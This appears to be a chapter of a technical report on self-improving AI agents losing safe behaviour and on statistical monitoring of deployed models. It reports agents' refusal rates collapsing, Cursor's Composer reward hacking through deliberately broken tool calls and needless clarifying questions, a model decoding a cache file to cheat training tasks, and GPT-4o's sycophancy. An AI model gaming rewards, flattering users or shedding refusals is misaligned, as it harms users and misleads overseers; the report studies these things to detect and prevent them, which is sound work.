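An agent can also lose the skill of refusing harmful requests, which ordinary tasks rarely test. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary software repairs for three rounds and stored the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it had stored any strategies and 54.4% afterwards.

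The same researchers used a program to improve a coding workflow over 20 rounds and kept the version that scored best on ordinary exercises. That version writes three answers and picks one. Given a harmful request, it tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most dangerous. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Later work repeated the finding with other agents. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models on the web and in a simulated household. They let the agents learn only from harmless tasks, then counted how many harmful tasks the agents carried out. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) describes models from three families that trained themselves for 500 steps. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) gives figures for an agent that operates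 a computer through its screen.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | Shao and colleagues |
| Workflow | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| Memory (GPT-4o) | Harmful browser tasks carried out | 37% | 51% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Weights | Harmful requests refused | 96–99% | 70–75% | *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* |
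| Weights | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | *A Cross-Scenario Survey* |

Zhao and colleagues also tested why harmless memories have this effect. Longer prompts can make models behave worse, so they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful browser tasks, close to its original 37%, so the effect came from the memories' content rather than their length. Most of the memories described how to complete a task, and none described when to stop. Giving the agent more of them at once made it less safe.

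Part of the increase reflects the agent becoming more able to complete harmful tasks, not more willing to attempt them. Three annotators read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that some notes had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so the agent now succeeded at a harmful task it had previously failed for a technical reason. This explained 18% to 39% of the cases in the household tests, depending on the model.

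ReasoningBank, the memory method in that browser test, had the smallest losses outside a task's own block in the forgetting study. So a method can look stable on ordinary skills while the agent becomes less safe. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a simulated personal assistant in *SEABench*. They ran each agent alongside a copy that could not change itself. The self-improving agents completed more tasks in all but one setting, but they made mistakes that the copies avoided, such as disclosing private information to the wrong person. Das and colleagues searched for tasks that would produce such failures, so their results show that the failures can happen, but not how often they would.

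The decline can come early or late. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, refusals fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps and later levelled off. In a simulated customer-service job, Shao and colleagues saw no change for 50 rounds, then a collapse by round 60. Between those rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds earn good ratings.

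*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that safety can also erode gradually. If an agent lost 1% of its remaining safe behaviour with each generation, it would lose about 40% after 50 generations, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and the curves that levelled off don't fit the pattern. But it shows why comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a serious decline.

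The type of harm also depends on which part of the agent changes. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) compares groups of agents that learned by retraining with groups that learned through shared memory. The memory groups lost their resistance to manipulation more slowly, but their truthfulness fell faster.

Several remedies help, though most are incomplete. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, which raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals among the agent's memories, which limited the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. The results were more encouraging in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), where agents learned from their own safety failures. They became harder to manipulate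 and completed more tasks while under attack. Self-improvement can therefore make an agent safer if safety is part of what it learns from.

### Damage that outlasts its repair

An unsafe version can stay in use even when a safe one is available. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studIed programs that check whether a user has permission to do something. The original program checks before every action. To save work, a model might rewrite it to store the result until the user's access token changes. This is safe at first and passes every test.

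The researchers then changed the rules so that someone else could withdraw a permission without changing the token. The shortcut now allowed forbidden actions, while the original program still worked. The failure began with a change in the world, but unlike the renamed field in the online shop, this change harmed only the modified version, so a rollback would have fixed the problem.

Whether the system recovered depended on how it chose which program to run. Choosing by old test scores kept an unsafe program in service in 22 of 48 runs of the improvement process, even though the archive from each of those 22 runs contained a correct program. Choosing by current test results instead produced a program that was correct on the main tests in every run, but separate tests still exposed unsafe behaviour in six.

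Refusing new edits did not stop the harm either. The researchers took 42 programs that had already failed and asked two models to repair each one. In 14 of the 84 attempts, every proposed repair failed its tests. In those 14 cases, keeping the current program always left an unsafe one running, while returning to the original always restored safety. Rolling back need not cancel the benefits of self-improvement. In the main experiment, systems that rolled back only to versions passing current tests ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by over 43%, not counting the cost of testing.

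### Would a lost skill return?

Most forgetting experiments stop too early to show whether the damage lasts. None of the four task streams in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* returns to an earlier kind of task. GEPA's 13-point loss on BFCL-Miss was measured only once, after 50 tasks of another kind. Another block of BFCL-Miss's incomplete requests might have restored the skill, perhaps faster than the agent first learned it, so the result doesn't show whether the loss was lasting.

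In the study's longest stream, GEPA's 6.8-point loss on BFCL-Miss became a 14-point gain after the agent trained on those tasks. This shows that practice can reverse interference, although the agent was learning the skill for the first time rather than recovering it.

GEPA did worse when the four kinds of task were mixed at random, so that each kept coming back. It finished only 0.9 points above its starting score, compared with 5.8 when the tasks came in blocks. Different tasks kept competing for space in the prompt, and the scores for both database skills ended lower than they began. Returning to old tasks may therefore not be enough when one short prompt has to serve them all.

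Recovery probably also depends on whether the update kept or deleted the old knowledge. ReasoningBank's notes remain in storage, so better retrieval could bring the skill back. If GEPA deletes advice from the prompt, the agent can recover it only if someone kept a copy or the agent learns it again.

The evidence against natural recovery is stronger for safe behaviour. Zhao and colleagues followed one agent through more than 800 steps of harmless tasks. The share of unsafe responses rose from about 52% to 55% and never returned to its starting level. The increase was small, but nothing in those tasks could have taught the agent to refuse harmful requests. A deployed agent might meet such requests more often, though it would learn to refuse them only if its feedback rewarded refusing. Recovery would not undo any harmful action the agent had already taken.

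## What happened when AI products in use got worse?

In the experiments described so far, a bad version harmed no customers. Three companies have published accounts of an AI product that got worse while people were relying on it. Only Composer, the model in Cursor's coding tool, was improving itself. People made the changes that caused the decline in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT, so those two cases are evidence about how companies detect drops in quality, not about self-improvement.

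### How Cursor retrains Composer

SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and has since renamed the tool Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The live retraining began before the sale.

Coding models like Composer do most of their training in simulated sessions. Jackson and colleagues explain that a simulation can copy a user's computer quite well, but not the user. Cursor therefore also trains the model on live sessions, a method it calls real-time RL (reinforcement learning).

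Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards and uses them to update the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its tests, including a benchmark called CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, the new version goes live. The cycle takes about five hours.

Cursor moves this fast because the method works best with data from the version being updated. Older data would make training harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even with fresh data the signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of sessions.

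Cursor has not published its reward formula. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the result. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two signs that Cursor uses when it tests harness changes. The first is the *keep rate*, the share of the agent's proposed code changes that are still in the user's code after a set time. The second comes from a language model that reads the user's replies for evidence of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or of dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error report.

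Cursor measured the benefit of live training with an A/B test, which compares results between users given different versions. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. If the 2.28% is a relative change and users had previously kept 80% of edits, they would then have kept 81.8%, a modest but useful gain for a product with so much traffic.

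### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behaviour that doesn't help the user. Such behaviour is called *reward hacking*, and Jackson and colleagues describe two examples from Composer's live training.

One involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because the failure then didn't count against it.

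A hypothetical example shows why broken calls could improve the model's score. Suppose a success scores 1 point and a failure scores −1. On a task that the model has a 30% chance of solving, an honest attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, so the honest attempt would again be the better choice.

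The other hack was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so Composer could not lose points for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions can be helpful, as the booking tasks with missing details showed, and Cursor wants the model to ask them when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Jackson and colleagues write that, if this is left unchecked, editing rates "decrease precipitously". Cursor noticed the fall by monitoring how often the agent edited, then changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

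The decline was degradation, not an exploratory dip, because it would have continued until someone intervened. Rolling back would have helped only temporarily, since the earlier version would have resumed training under the same reward and probably drifted the same way.

The keep rate could have risen during the decline. In a hypothetical set of 100 requests, 80 need easy edits and 20 need risky ones. Users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones, so they keep 80 of the 100 edits. If the model stops making risky edits, users keep 72 of the 80 it still makes. The keep rate rises from 80% to 90%, but users have eight fewer useful edits. Jackson and colleagues don't date the hacks, so it is unclear whether either affected the A/B results.

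Comparing each version only with the last could miss such a decline, as with the gradual loss of safe behaviour. A model that changes every five hours can go through 33 versions in a week. If each version edited 0.5% less often than the last, the model would be editing about 15% less often by the end of the week.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there is no check outside the benchmark to show that the score is wrong. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish. Each attempted hack therefore "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

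The argument has some merit. By asking questions, the model exploited the way Cursor scored a conversation with a person, which a simulated user might not have reproduced. But both hacks arose while the model was already learning from real users. Their annoyance could correct the model only if it affected the reward, and in these cases it evidently didn't, or not strongly enough. Jackson and colleagues make their claim conditional on a reward that "truly captures what users want", and a reward hack is by definition a case where it doesn't. A separate count of edits exposed the question-asking.

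Cursor has also caught its model cheating in simulations. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and decoded it to recover the form of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor found both cases using AI agents as monitors, so it learned of the problem without any customer having a bad session.

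The harm from the live hacks fell on users. Heule and Katz write that tool errors can be "extremely harmful" to a session, because the error stays in the text the model works from and makes its later decisions worse. Sometimes the agent goes off course completely. An unnecessary question does less harm, but it still delays the work. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many sessions the hacks affected or how long they lasted, so nobody outside the company can weigh the harm against the gains.

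In the Sequoia Capital interview, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of Cursor's training infrastructure, said that a failed simulated attempt wastes some processor time, but live users are in effect taking part in an A/B test, and strange output gives them a bad experience. Simulation also lets the model make 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task, which shows more precisely what works than the single attempt a live user provides.

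Cassano added that the model has to be good before live training starts, because people won't use a bad model or give it feedback. This limits how bad a useful dip can be, since a new version that drives users away also loses the feedback it needs to recover.

Live use gives Cursor information that simulations lack, which is a reason to monitor live sessions closely, but it doesn't reduce the users' losses. Cursor now has alerts that might catch something like the broken calls sooner. According to Heule and Katz, any unexplained type of tool error triggers an alert when it exceeds a fixed rate. Familiar errors, such as invalid arguments, trigger one when they rise well above the normal level for that tool and model. If Cursor recalculated that normal level for every new version, a slow increase in broken calls would also raise the threshold for the second kind of alert.

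### Three faults in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, traces a wave of complaints about Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to three changes staff had made to the harness. The changes also affected two related products.

| Change | Purpose | Went live | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Shorter waits | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
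| Clear old reasoning from idle sessions | Faster, cheaper restarts | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Limit the length of answers | Less wordy output | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium because, at high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly less intelligent results with much shorter delays on most tasks, which the company judged a good trade. Whether the product got worse therefore depended on how much a user valued speed. Anthropic told users about the new default and showed them how to change it, but most kept it. After more complaints, the company decided it had made the wrong trade and restored the higher default.

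A bug deleted more of Claude's old reasoning than Anthropic intended. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation, so it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. As Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug probably also used up their allowances faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would otherwise have reused.

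The length limit was a single instruction in the prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Staff tested it for several weeks and saw no regressions. During the later investigation, they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both models tested, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and with enough tests one will show a drop by chance. But removing one sentence takes little effort, so it made sense to act on weak evidence.

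A self-improving agent could make the same kinds of changes to its own harness. An automatic loop that relied on the tests Anthropic originally ran would also have accepted the length limit.

### Why the complaints looked like noise

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March but didn't finish the last repair until 20 April, 47 days after the first change. It found the early reports "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". At first, neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems.

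The faults were hard to see partly because they affected different users at different times. Someone who never left a session idle for an hour wouldn't have encountered the reasoning bug. The effort setting and the reasoning bug overlapped for 12 days, and the length limit came later. Together, the three faults looked like a broad but inconsistent decline with no obvious common cause.

Anthropic's own experiments also made the bug harder to find. Staff were using a version that included an unrelated test of how the system queued messages. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tried the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use within the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

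Users also had trouble interpreting the evidence. One posted a detailed analysis of stored sessions, estimating that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shorter by late February. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied in early April that the analysis was probably misleading because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's reasoning and storing it in users' session files, but the model was still reasoning as before. He pointed instead to two deliberate changes, including the lower default effort.

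Cherny's objection to the method was reasonable, but the users had noticed a real decline, even though they measured it badly. The effort setting was one cause. The reasoning bug was also active by then, but Cherny's reply doesn't mention it, and the company had not yet identified it as a cause. In the same discussion, a user who hadn't known about the new default estimated that they had lost perhaps a day's work because of it.

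Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on 16 April, describes users trading examples and test results for several weeks. Anthropic's known changes also did little to settle many users' suspicion, reported in the article, that the company had weakened the model on purpose to save money or free computing power for other work. Anthropic denied this. By 16 April it had dealt with the effort setting and the reasoning bug, but the length limit went live that day. Complaints at that point could have been about faults that no longer existed or one that had only just begun, so their number was a poor guide to the state of the product at the time.

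The complaints nevertheless led Anthropic to the faults. It credited users who sent feedback or posted specific examples that staff could reproduce. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company, also concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" and that the models were not to blame. An operator who had dismissed the complaints as noise because the tests looked normal would have been wrong.

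Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt, and to use a more gradual release for any change that might make the agent less intelligent.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that had looked good in its tests. It began releasing the update, a new version of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes users' reports that the new version praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. This tendency to please people at the expense of honesty is called *sycophancy*.

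OpenAI published two accounts of why GPT‑4o became sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback. An answer can please someone in the moment and still serve them badly over weeks of use. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, gave a more complicated explanation.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

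In a made-up example of how this can happen, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on main reward | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Switching from the first set of weights to the second makes training favour flattery instead of honesty, even though the answers and how people rate them stay the same.

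Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests generally showed good results, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. The company had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was mostly about tone and style, and none specifically reported flattery. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

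The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users approve of flattery, it will raise the score both in training and in the test, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the model has improved. Shao and colleagues' simulated support agent went wrong in a similar way when it learned that refunds earn good ratings.

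OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update had been in use for about five days, in a product with some 500 million weekly users. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

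OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good, which gives more weight to doubts like those its testers raised.

### What the three cases have in common

The products had all passed their makers' checks, but they got worse in ways those checks did not measure well. Composer began editing less despite its tests, Anthropic's tests missed a fault that appeared only after an idle hour, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. More data of the same kind would not have solved the problem, and it might have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update.

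The companies seem to have noticed changes in behaviour sooner when they were widespread and easy to see. OpenAI's update reached everyone within two days, and people could see the flattery in a single reply. Claude Code's faults were scattered, and a user had to compare sessions over time to suspect them. Gradual changes to a self-improving agent would be more like the Claude Code case, possibly with many more versions to search through.

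Waiting would not have fixed any of these faults, because the released versions of Claude Code and GPT-4o were not learning from their mistakes, and Composer was learning to make its mistake more often. We can't infer from these cases that declines in live products rarely recover, because companies tend to explain failures that customers have noticed or that make a good engineering story once solved. If a new version had performed slightly worse for three days and then improved, the public would probably never have heard about the decline.

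## How can a monitor tell a real loss from noise?

When users began complaining about Claude Code, Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Statistical tests limit how often an operator mistakes bad luck for a real loss. Operators can also use them to calculate how many tasks it takes to detect a loss of a given size. That number is often large, and an agent that changes every few hours may change again before its operators have collected enough results.

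### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

An ordinary significance test assumes that someone chooses the number of tasks in advance and checks the results once. At the common 5% level, an agent that has not degraded then has a one in twenty chance of setting off a false alarm. But operators check dashboards every day and react to the first significant drop. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance rises above 5%. Statisticians call this repeated checking *peeking*.

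An operator who tests each week's results separately at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, since 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93. Testing all the results so far each week lowers that chance, because successive checks share most of their data, but the chance still grows with the number of checks. With a standard two-sided test, it rises from 5% for a single check to about 19% for ten evenly spaced checks and about 32% for fifty.

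In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated a stream of successes and failures whose true success rate never changed. They used a standard method that should be wrong at most 10% of the time, but its error rate soon exceeded that limit when they recalculated it as new results arrived. They also tried dividing the permitted error among the checks. This controls false alarms but ignores the overlap between checks, so it requires more evidence than necessary and detects a real loss more slowly.

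ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, points out that a self-improving agent may judge hundreds of proposed changes on the same small set of test tasks, which gives lucky changes many chances to be accepted. In one pool of 100 skills that Zeng and colleagues tested, about 30% made the agent worse. Among the skills that a single test run favoured, the estimated share was 62%, though that estimate is very uncertain. AI judges that read the full record of each attempt did no better.

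### Testing by betting

An *anytime-valid test* is a statistical test that people can check continuously without raising its false-alarm rate. Netflix uses these tests when it tries out new software on a small share of its traffic.

ZayxShawn's version works like a betting game. The current agent and a changed one attempt the same tasks, and the test counts only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each counted result, bets half of its money on the changed agent. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The agent adopts the change if the money reaches 20 units.

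If the change makes no difference, wins and losses are equally likely and the bets are fair, so the money stays at one unit on average. By Ville's inequality, there is then at most a one in twenty chance that the money will *ever* reach 20 units. This limit covers the whole game, so checking more often doesn't raise it.

To monitor a live agent, an operator can reverse the bet and stake half the money on the reference version each time. Eight straight wins for the reference version would raise the alarm, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. If the reference version won 75% of the tasks that counted, an alarm would typically take about 23 of them. If it won 60%, the money would tend to shrink, because half is too large a stake for such a small advantage. Betting a fifth each time would work, but an alarm would typically take about 150 tasks. An anytime-valid test limits false alarms at any stake, but a poorly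 chosen stake can make it miss real losses.

ZayxShawn tested the method on small language models that rewrote their own prompts for school mathematics and science questions. In one mathematics experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random. Keeping every change that scored higher led to 13 to 21 changes per run, and a separate audit found that 72% to 100% of them did not help. The weakest model lost 4.9 points with this rule. The betting test accepted less than one change per run, and accuracy stayed within about a point of its starting value.

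An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as the betting test, so most of the benefit came from using a proper test at all. The betting test's caution also made it miss some real gains. When ZayxShawn planted an improvement worth about 18 points, the test captured 14 on average.

The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless changes may accept about five. *SGM* (2025) therefore assigns an error level to each attempt to confirm a change, and counts failed attempts too. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one way to divide a total error budget, giving attempt *i* a share proportional to 1/*i*². With a total of 5%, the first attempt gets 3% and the tenth only 0.03%. In the betting game, the bet on the tenth change would have to turn one unit into about 3,300. This limits false acceptances over a long series of changes, but it makes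 later improvements, and later losses, much harder to confirm.

### An alarm that ignores harmless changes

A live agent's inputs change all the time, and many changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed an alarm for a fixed model that responds only when errors rise by more than a chosen amount. Their rule is to raise the alarm when

*L*(*t*) > *U* + *ε*

*L*(*t*) is a lower bound, valid at every time *t*, on the model's average error rate in live use up to that time. *U* is an upper bound on its error rate on the original data. The tolerance, *ε*, is the increase that operators accept. To avoid raising alarms too readily, the rule assumes that the model's live error rate is as low, and its original error rate as high, as the evidence plausibly allows. If the two bounds have error levels *δ*₁ and *δ*₂, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most *δ*₁ + *δ*₂. An operator of a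 self-improving agent can use the reference version's error rate for *U*.

One experiment used distorted images of handwritten digits and a tolerance of ten points. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently set off the alarm, although to a person this looks like the least harmful distortion. In another experiment, with a tolerance of five points, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set it off. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would have raised many useless alarms.

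Suppose we know that the reference version succeeds on 80% of tasks, and we accept a loss of five points. The alarm should then go off only when we are confident that the live agent's true success rate is below 75%. For a single check after *n* tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided 95% margin of √(ln 20 / (2*n*)). With 1,000 tasks, the margin is 3.9 points.

If the agent succeeded on 71% of those tasks, its true rate is plausibly at most 74.9%, so the loss is excessive. If it succeeded on 73%, its true rate could be as high as 76.9%, and the alarm stays off. The agent may still have exceeded the limit in that case, but 1,000 tasks are too few to show it.

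The margin has to be wider if we check continuously. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a formula for an anytime-valid margin, which holds however often we check. Adapted to successes and failures, at the same one-sided 95% level, the margin is 0.85 × √((ln ln 2*n* + 0.72 ln 104)/*n*).

| Tasks so far | Margin for one planned check | Alarm below | Margin for continuous checking | Alarm below |
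|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.7 points | 66.3% | 13.6 points | 61.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 71.1% | 6.2 points | 68.8% |
| 5,000 | 1.7 points | 73.3% | 2.8 points | 72.2% |

With continuous checking, a rate of 71% after 1,000 tasks no longer sets off the alarm. If the rate stayed at 71%, the alarm would come after about 2,500 tasks, compared with about 940 for one planned check. The online shop from the earlier example, which handles 200 conversations a week, would wait twelve weeks instead of five. But an operator can't time a single planned check correctly without knowing when the damage will begin.

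Hoeffding's inequality gives wide margins because it allows for the most variable results possible. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that adapt to the actual variation were much tighter and detected losses sooner. But we rarely know the reference rate exactly. If it were also estimated from 1,000 tasks, and we split the 5% error equally between the two bounds, each would need a margin of 4.3 points. Even a single planned check would then raise the alarm only if the observed rate fell below 66.4%.

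The alarm also can't tell damage from world drift. Running both versions on the same tasks, as in the betting game, removes that ambiguity.

### Detecting a recent change

Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm tracks average performance since monitoring began, so a long good record can mask a recent drop. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its first 10,000 tasks and then falls to 70%. Its overall average would fall to 75% only after another 10,000 tasks, and the alarm would come even later. A *change detector* is designed to detect the drop itself.

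The classic example is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a score that rises with each failure, falls with each success and never goes below zero, so old successes can't build up and hide a new problem. When CUSUM is set to detect a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70%, each failure adds ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, and each success subtracts 0.13. The score keeps returning to zero while the agent is healthy, but after the fall it tends to climb until it reaches the alarm level.

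A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay.

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Approximate delay after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | At least 1,000 tasks | 245 tasks |
| 9.2 | At least 10,000 tasks | 327 tasks |

For the shop, the lower level could give a false alarm every five weeks. The higher level raises that to at least fifty weeks and adds less than half a week to the delay, so it is probably the better choice. These figures depend on knowing both rates in advance. If the agent actually fell to 77%, the score would still tend to drift downwards, and an alarm could take a very long time.

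Shekhar and Ramdas's detector doesn't need the two rates. After each task, it calculates one range of plausible success rates from the full history and another by working backwards from the latest result. Working backwards amounts to trying every recent period, from the last few tasks to the entire record. If the two ranges don't overlap, it reports a change. The detector suits operators who don't know whether to look for a sudden collapse or a slow decline.

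The detector responds to improvements as well as losses, so someone must check the direction of the change. It also needs enough results from before the change to estimate normal performance. If an agent gets worse almost immediately after release, its record looks as if it had always performed badly, and only a comparison with the reference version would reveal the loss.

Shekhar and Ramdas show that a detector can keep the chance of even one false alarm below a fixed level forever, but it may then react very slowly, especially to changes that come late. An operator who wants fast warnings has to accept an occasional false one, which is easier when an alarm leads to an investigation than when it triggers an automatic rollback.

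### Monitoring when nobody knows the outcome

All these methods depend on knowing whether the agent succeeded. The shop may not learn that an answer about refunds was wrong until the customer complains, and many customers never do.

One approach is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors, as Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) did in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. The second model's estimates were poor, usually accounting for less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the method only requires it to separate cases with large errors from the rest. The researchers used cases with known answers to choose a cutoff for the estimates, then tracked how many live cases exceeded it.

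The cutoff monitor was tested on thousands of artificial changes to tables of data such as house prices and bicycle rentals. It caught 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the estimated errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, where the changes came from real differences between states and years, the cutoff monitor caught 48% of the harmful changes and the simpler monitor caught 1%. In that test, 2% of the cutoff monitor's alarms were false.

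The guarantee against false alarms assumes that the second model will not wrongly flag good cases more often in live use than it did before. Nobody can check this without knowing the outcomes. The assumption is especially doubtful for a self-improving agent, because the second model learned from mistakes made by an older version of the agent. When Composer began asking unnecessary questions to avoid risky edits, a model trained on its earlier coding errors might not have flagged the problem.

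Checking some outcomes by hand is safer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human-checked answers with many scored by another model. Suppose an AI judge scores 1,500 conversations and marks 15% as failures. People check another 100 and mark 22% as failures, while the judge marks only 14% of the same 100. The judge's rate is eight points too low on that sample, so the method adds eight points to the 15% and estimates a failure rate of 23%. It can also give the judge's scores less weight when they have predicted the human results poorly.

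This correction works even if the judge is bad, though a bad judge saves less effort. But the human-checked cases must be a random sample of current traffic. If people check only the conversations that customers complain about, the correction will be wrong.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions, then made the questions harder. Each step supplied one answer with a known outcome and 15 without. The model's error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500 on average, compared with about step 530 for a monitor that used only the known outcomes. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the combined method's average fell to about step 450.

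That is an improvement, but even with the best judge the delay was 170 steps, or about 2,700 answers. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm unless they specified otherwise, and allowing a smaller chance would have meant a longer delay. In a similar test with images, the combined method raised the alarm 160 steps after errors passed the limit, while a monitor that used only known outcomes took 200 steps. A monitor that used no known outcomes never raised the alarm.

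### How a judge's errors hide a loss

Many companies would have to rely on AI judges, since people can't read every transcript, but these judges often make mistakes. In *VeriCUA* (2026), judges that relied on a model able to read images scored agents operating phones and computers, and wrongly accepted between 15% and 28% of failed attempts in three environments. In *OpenComputer* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people on 95 of 120 tasks, while checks written as ordinary code agreed on 113. The code could inspect the software's final state directly, while the judge saw only part of it.

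A judge's overall accuracy can hide missed failures. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches no failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring what share of the agent's errors the judge accepts.

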